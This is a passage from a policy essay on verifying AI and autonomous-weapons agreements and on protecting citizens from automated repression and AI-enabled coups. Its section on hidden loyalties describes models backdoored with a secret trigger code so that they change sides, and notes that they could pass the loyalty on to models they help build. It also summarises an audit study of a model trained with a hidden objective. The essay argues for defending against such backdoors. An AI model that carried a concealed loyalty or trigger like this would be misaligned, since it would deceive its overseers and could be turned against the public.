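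False alarms are the other difficulty. If inspectors monitored 500 honest sites and each had a 1% chance of looking suspicious in any quarter, they would face an average of five false alarms a quarter. If there were also one real violation, and inspectors had an 80% chance of detecting it, only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. A treaty that let members resume the AI race after a single alarm could collapse even if no one had cheated.

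### Weapons that change overnight

Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on any kind of AI training. A drone that selects its own target may have the same camera, radio, small computer and explosive as one flown by a soldier. The difference is in the software, which an army can replace on thousands of drones overnight.

An inspector could read a drone's code and confirm that every strike needs an operator's approval, but a software update could remove that requirement the next day. In principle, drones could be designed to install only updates that both sides had approved. But no army would let an enemy veto its software updates, particularly during a war, when it needs them often to get around jamming. Even an honest army might keep an autonomous mode ready in case it lost contact with its drones.

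A weapon's hardware can show that no human is approving its targets if the weapon has no means of receiving instructions after launch. A radio does not prove that a human is approving them, because the weapon may attack without waiting for a reply.

Governments could try to check how armies had used their weapons rather than what the weapons could do. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep secure records of each attack, including the operator's order, that would reveal any later changes. Investigators could ask for the record of a particular strike. This might expose a pattern of illegal attacks and would give commanders a reason to be careful. It would not prevent a surprise attack, and a government that had not been defeated in a war could refuse to hand over the records.

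A treaty could also limit things that inspectors can see, such as large armed drones or trucks that launch hundreds of small ones. American and Soviet negotiators did this in 1972 when they limited missile launchers, because satellites could count silos and submarines. They did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries later added thousands. Counting would be even less useful for small drones, since Ukraine alone makes millions of them a year and civilian factories can produce many of the parts.

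The Shenzhen understanding covers the kind of behaviour that is hardest to check. A ban on letting AI start a war could still be worth having, since governments have their own reasons not to hand that decision to a machine. A promise not to let AI make smaller battlefield decisions will probably not last long if it can't be verified, because autonomy brings an immediate advantage there.

### The record of chemical weapons inspections

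The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, resembles an AI agreement because ordinary industry uses many of the same materials as weapons makers. Members must declare their weapons and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague. Its inspectors watch weapons being destroyed, and before the pandemic they also visited about 240 civilian plants a year. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but the inspected country can cover equipment or papers unrelated to the complaint.

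The inspectors have done very well with declared weapons. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every member's declared stockpile, including those of the United States and Russia, for a total of more than 72,000 tonnes.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have done much worse with weapons that countries hid than with declared ones. In 2017 they confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. The following March, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept some back, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after 2013.

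Inspections on demand might have helped check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member asked for one in its first 25 years. A government that makes an accusation risks retaliation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused country looks innocent. The host can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. A similar delay in AI inspections would leave enough time to delete a data centre's files, though not to remove a large data centre itself.

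This record suggests that inspectors could confirm that known AI data centres were keeping to a limit, but that finding secret ones would depend mainly on intelligence gathering. An agreement would also need routine surprise inspections, so that inspecting a site did not imply an accusation.

Even good evidence does not guarantee a response. In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé warned in his article *After Detection—What?* that governments thought too little about how they would punish a violation. Syria's case supports his warning. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks there. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, eight years after it joined.

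The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not punish either of them for breaking an AI agreement. The most likely penalty is that the other country would resume racing. If both depended on foreign chips, the countries that make the chips could also stop deliveries within days. This would hurt the violator sooner than a renewed race would, and it would not require anyone to build a more dangerous model. The chip-making countries would have to agree in advance to do this, because a government that has already caught a superpower cheating may no longer be willing to say so.

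## Protecting people from their own government under an international agreement

Suppose inspectors overcame all these difficulties and two powers kept their agreement perfectly. Each has 50 million people and 1 million armed drones run by equally good AI. Neither can defeat the other, so neither tries. Each ruler then uses the drones at home to break up protests, arrest opponents and postpone elections indefinitely. Neither ruler has broken the agreement, because it limits only what the two powers can do to each other.

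Large cuts in both forces might not help the citizens much. If A and B each scrapped 90% of their drones, the balance between them would still be one to one, but a ruler's power at home depends on the number of drones per citizen. By the rough rule of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, each ruler's remaining 100,000 drones could control a capital of 5 million people if one drone could do one person's job.

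Rulers at peace with each other may cooperate against their subjects. After Napoleon's defeat, Russia, Austria and Prussia kept the peace among themselves for decades, and in 1849 the tsar sent about 200,000 troops to help Austria crush a revolution in Hungary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two nations might one day verifiably bind their automated militaries to a treaty. Such a treaty could forbid attacks on citizens, but it could also oblige each army to rescue the other nation's ruler from a revolt.

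A balance of power between states still gives citizens some protection. A government that feels safe has a weaker excuse for emergency powers, and its citizens can sometimes flee to a rival state. More than 2.5 million East Germans left for the West between 1949 and 1961, until their government built a wall to stop them.

### Rules for war and rules for policing

The law of armed conflict covers wars, including civil wars. It generally allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers without warning, even those who are retreating. Policing comes under human rights law, which is much stricter. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

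The UN talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on war. In December 2025 the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had a provisionally agreed draft. Its *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit attacks on civilians with such weapons and require human judgement and control over their use. The draft doesn't mention policing or human rights law, though its references to "international law" arguably include human rights law. The convention under which the experts meet covers only armed conflict, so using a drone to shoot a civilian might break the new rules during a civil war but not at a demonstration.

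Governments could extend the draft to policing with little new text, because its proposed limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it attacks would make sense in a city at peace too. Governments could also negotiate in another forum. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) notes that the UN General Assembly and the Human Rights Council have discussed these weapons, and neither body has to confine itself to war.

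In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at protests and other assemblies. But the committee's interpretations are not binding, and it has no inspectors. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

A ruler may also try to choose whichever body of law is more convenient. Russia called its second war in Chechnya a counter-terrorist operation, although its forces bombed towns. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights found that one of these bombings, in 2000, had violated the right to life. A ruler with autonomous weapons could call an uprising a police matter to avoid a treaty about war, or call a protest an armed conflict to justify killing.

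Human Rights Watch has studied autonomous weapons in policing since *Shaking the Foundations* (2014). It argues that a machine could not reliably tell violent protesters from peaceful ones, judge how much force to use or calm people down. This argument will weaken as AI improves, and a drone that could pick out every organiser in a crowd would be more useful to a dictator than an inaccurate one. Human Rights Watch also argues, drawing partly on the philosopher Peter Asaro, that if people are afraid enough of automated violence, they will stay at home and the ruler will seldom have to use it. This second argument doesn't depend on the machines working badly. Human Rights Watch therefore wants a treaty that covers any use of force, in war or in policing.

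### The exception for tear gas

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention banned the use of riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, but deliberately let police use them on crowds. A government can therefore use tear gas on its own unarmed citizens but not on an invading army. One reason is that soldiers who see gas may assume it is nerve gas and reply in kind. Another is that police without tear gas might fire bullets instead. Someone could defend police drones in a similar way, since officers may shoot because they fear for their lives and a drone would not.

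Police have often abused the exception. *Development and use of riot control agents* (Crowley and Dando, 2025) describes officers using these chemicals to punish protesters and prisoners, sometimes in confined spaces, where exposure can kill. An article from the Indian think tank IDSA (2018) noted that no member had publicly raised such a case at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

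The exception also makes the ban on wartime use harder to maintain, because companies can keep developing drones and ground robots that spread tear gas over wide areas, and armies can use the same equipment. OPCW experts who visited Ukraine recorded evidence that drones had dropped tear-gas grenades on Ukrainian positions. They did not identify who was responsible, and Russia denies that it was. The convention also leaves "law enforcement" vague. According to Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020), this allowed the US Senate to specify situations in which American troops may still use tear gas.

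OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) rules out spraying such chemicals for law enforcement. Russian forces used one in 2002 to end a siege in a Moscow theatre, and it killed 125 people. Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* reports that 85 members voted for the decision, 33 abstained and 10, including China and Russia, voted against it. Russia's envoy complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, according to TASS. Crowley and Dando support the decision but also want a definition and a list of the chemicals.

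The OPCW decision is an encouraging precedent because it applied an arms treaty to policing over the objections of two major powers. The majority could do this only because the OPCW can decide such questions by vote, whereas the UN talks on autonomous weapons require consensus. However, the decision did not restrict ordinary tear gas or send inspectors to police stations.

### How a few people could seize a state

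In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger from inside a country. They warn that AI systems could be openly or secretly loyal to particular people, and that a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anything their opponents have.

80,000 Hours points out that coups have almost never happened in mature democracies. But past plotters needed many people to help them or at least stand aside, so this record is weaker evidence about a country with an automated army.

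The simplest safeguard is to ban autonomous lethal force in policing. The ban would have to cover soldiers operating at home, because otherwise a ruler could send the army's drones. It would also have to define human control strictly, or it might allow one officer to approve targets for hundreds of drones. A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow police to kill with remote-controlled ones, as Dallas police did in 2016 when they used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman. A ruler attempting a coup would ignore the ban, but police who had never bought or trained with autonomous weapons could not start using them immediately.

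Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful AI among several institutions so that none has exclusive access. If a parliament's own auditors had models as good as the president's, they would be more likely to notice a plot. Wider access also gives criminals and spies more opportunities to steal or misuse the models, so governments would probably have to limit it to vetted staff.

### Dividing command

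Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want governments to ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A law could require three of five officials to approve any armed use of drones within the country. If each official independently had a 10% chance of supporting a coup, the chance that at least three would support it would be about 0.9%. But if the president appointed all five and each had an 80% chance of going along, the chance would be about 94%. The rule protects citizens only if different institutions choose the officials, such as parliament, the courts and regional governments.

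Saddam Hussein divided his forces among the regular army, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard. This protected him from a coup by any one of them, but it did not protect Iraqis from him, since all three answered to him. It also made it harder for the forces to fight together.

Regional control of force can also leave people unprotected. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the guard and sent in federal paratroopers to protect the students. If every governor could have vetoed the use of force, the students would not have had that protection. But a president who can overrule governors can also use that power for worse purposes.

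If one company supplies all of a military's drones, someone who controls the company's software updates could take over every unit at once, even if command is formally divided. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore suggest buying military AI from several providers. That would limit the damage from one compromised company, as long as the providers did not all build on the same underlying model.

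### A duty to refuse

Parliaments could also require any AI the armed forces buy to refuse unlawful orders. Human soldiers already have a similar duty. A German soldier, for example, must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime.

Lawmakers would have to decide how broad the duty should be. A short list of forbidden acts, such as firing on a parliament or arresting judges, would be easy to test in simulations, but a ruler could find a way around it. A general duty to obey the law would cover more cases, but it would be much harder to test and would offer little protection if the ruler controlled the legislature. In March 1933, with communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the chamber, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without its consent. A machine that followed only the latest statute might have obeyed him after that vote.

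A ruler could also conceal the purpose of an order by dividing it into parts. One system might close a road, another shut down a telephone exchange and a third guard a building against "terrorists", without any of them having enough information to recognise a coup. This works on people too. Many conscripts in Turkey's failed coup of 2016 said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise. But those soldiers could see the crowds and hear what they were shouting, whereas a ruler might control everything that reached a machine's sensors.

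The duty also has to survive changes to the software. A country could require a court and a parliamentary committee to approve any retraining that affected the duty, and keep a record of the retraining that neither the army nor the developer could alter. But the country would still need some way to correct errors. If nobody could change the machines' rules, the machines might keep enforcing an old constitution after citizens had lawfully replaced it.

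### Searching for hidden loyalties

An auditor can test a model in simulated coups, examine its training data and look inside the model for signs of a hidden goal. Tests alone are not enough, because an insider could make the model change sides when it receives a secret code. If the code were 20 letters and digits long, there would be about 10^31 possibilities, and an auditor trying a billion a second would need hundreds of trillions of years to go through them all.

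In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The result is encouraging, but the hidden goal was not a political loyalty, and someone planting a real one would try much harder to hide it.

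Auditors will increasingly need AI to do this work, and the AI they use might share the loyalty they are looking for. 80,000 Hours warns that secretly loyal systems could pass their loyalty on to the models they help to build. Auditors could use models from competing developers, but if one company had much better AI than everyone else, those models might not be good enough to find the loyalty.

### Keeping people in the force

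A law could reserve some jobs for people, such as loading weapons, approving targets and maintaining communications. If it required one officer for every ten armed drones used at home, a force of 1 million drones would need 100,000 officers. Ordinary police hiring rules would also have to apply, or the ruler could still choose all 100,000 from one party or region.

People assigned to check an AI system's decisions may stop exercising real judgment. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza, an account that Israel's army disputed. A minimum time for each decision would help. This would be more practical in policing than in war, because police dealing with a demonstration can usually wait, while an army under missile attack may have only seconds to respond.

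### Whether rivals would accept inspectors

States can enforce limits on missiles by threatening to build more if a rival does. Threats like this don't work against domestic repression, because if one government starts shooting protesters, its rival gains nothing by shooting its own. The rival might not even want the other country's citizens to be safer, and a ruler who plans to use drones against citizens at home has no reason to invite inspectors.

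Each power would also fear what the other's inspectors might learn. An inspector who knew how a government controlled its police drones would know how to disable them or whom to bribe. China would probably regard such inspections as interference in its internal affairs, and few American politicians would defend letting Chinese officials inspect the FBI.

Rivals do care about each other's internal forces when those forces could fight abroad. When the OPCW decided against nervous-system chemicals in policing, the US State Department said that countries could no longer hide work on an offensive capability "under the guise of" law enforcement, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The American *Condition 10(C) Report* says the effort behind the decision was partly a response to concerns about Iran and Russia.

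The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe included a rule to stop governments from hiding part of their army in the interior ministry. Each country could keep up to 1,000 armoured infantry fighting vehicles in its internal security forces, and any beyond that number counted towards its military limit. A treaty on armed drones would need a similar rule, because new software could turn a police drone into a military one. Inspectors could count the drones without learning much about how the police used them, but they could not tell from the count whether the police were abusing people.

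More than 40 European states let a committee of the Council of Europe visit police stations and prisons to look for ill-treatment. The committee does not need permission for each visit, but it normally publishes its findings only if the government agrees. Russia accepted these visits for more than two decades but moved to leave the system in 2025, and neither China nor the United States has joined a similar UN scheme. This suggests that democracies might accept inspections of automated police forces, but the governments most likely to misuse those forces would refuse or eventually withdraw.

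### What one country can do alone

A country can protect its own citizens from automated repression without its rivals' agreement, and most of the safeguards would do little to weaken its military.

| Safeguard | Likely effect on strength against foreign enemies |
|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous lethal force in policing | Very small, if the army can still use such weapons against an invader |
| Joint approval for armed use at home | Small, but it could delay the response to a disguised attack |
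| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Mixed, because it could prevent war crimes but an enemy might trick it into refusing valid orders |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Positive, because they could also find foreign sabotage |
| People in key roles | Small in policing, possibly large on a fast-moving battlefield |

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the US Army's role in enforcing domestic law, and the United States still became the world's strongest military power. Automated forces could likewise follow stricter rules at home than abroad. This distinction is difficult to apply when an enemy looks like a civilian. In February 2014, armed men without insignia seized the regional parliament in Crimea, and Russia at first denied that they were its soldiers. If a country required several officials to approve the use of force at home, they would need to be able to meet within minutes for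 such an attack.

The country's own later governments are the bigger threat to these safeguards. 80,000 Hours notes that power-seeking people in authority might remove limits that get in their way. Courts can also be too slow. President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. A federal judge ruled in September that the government had broken the 1878 law, but by then most of the troops had left, and an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

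An international agreement could make the safeguards harder to remove, even if no rival joined it. In 2007 the Philippines ratified a UN protocol that abolishes the death penalty and has no exit clause. Ten years later President Rodrigo Duterte's allies passed a bill to restore the death penalty in the lower house. Opponents cited the protocol, and the bill stalled in the Senate. The protocol gave them a strong argument, but they also needed a Senate willing to resist the president.
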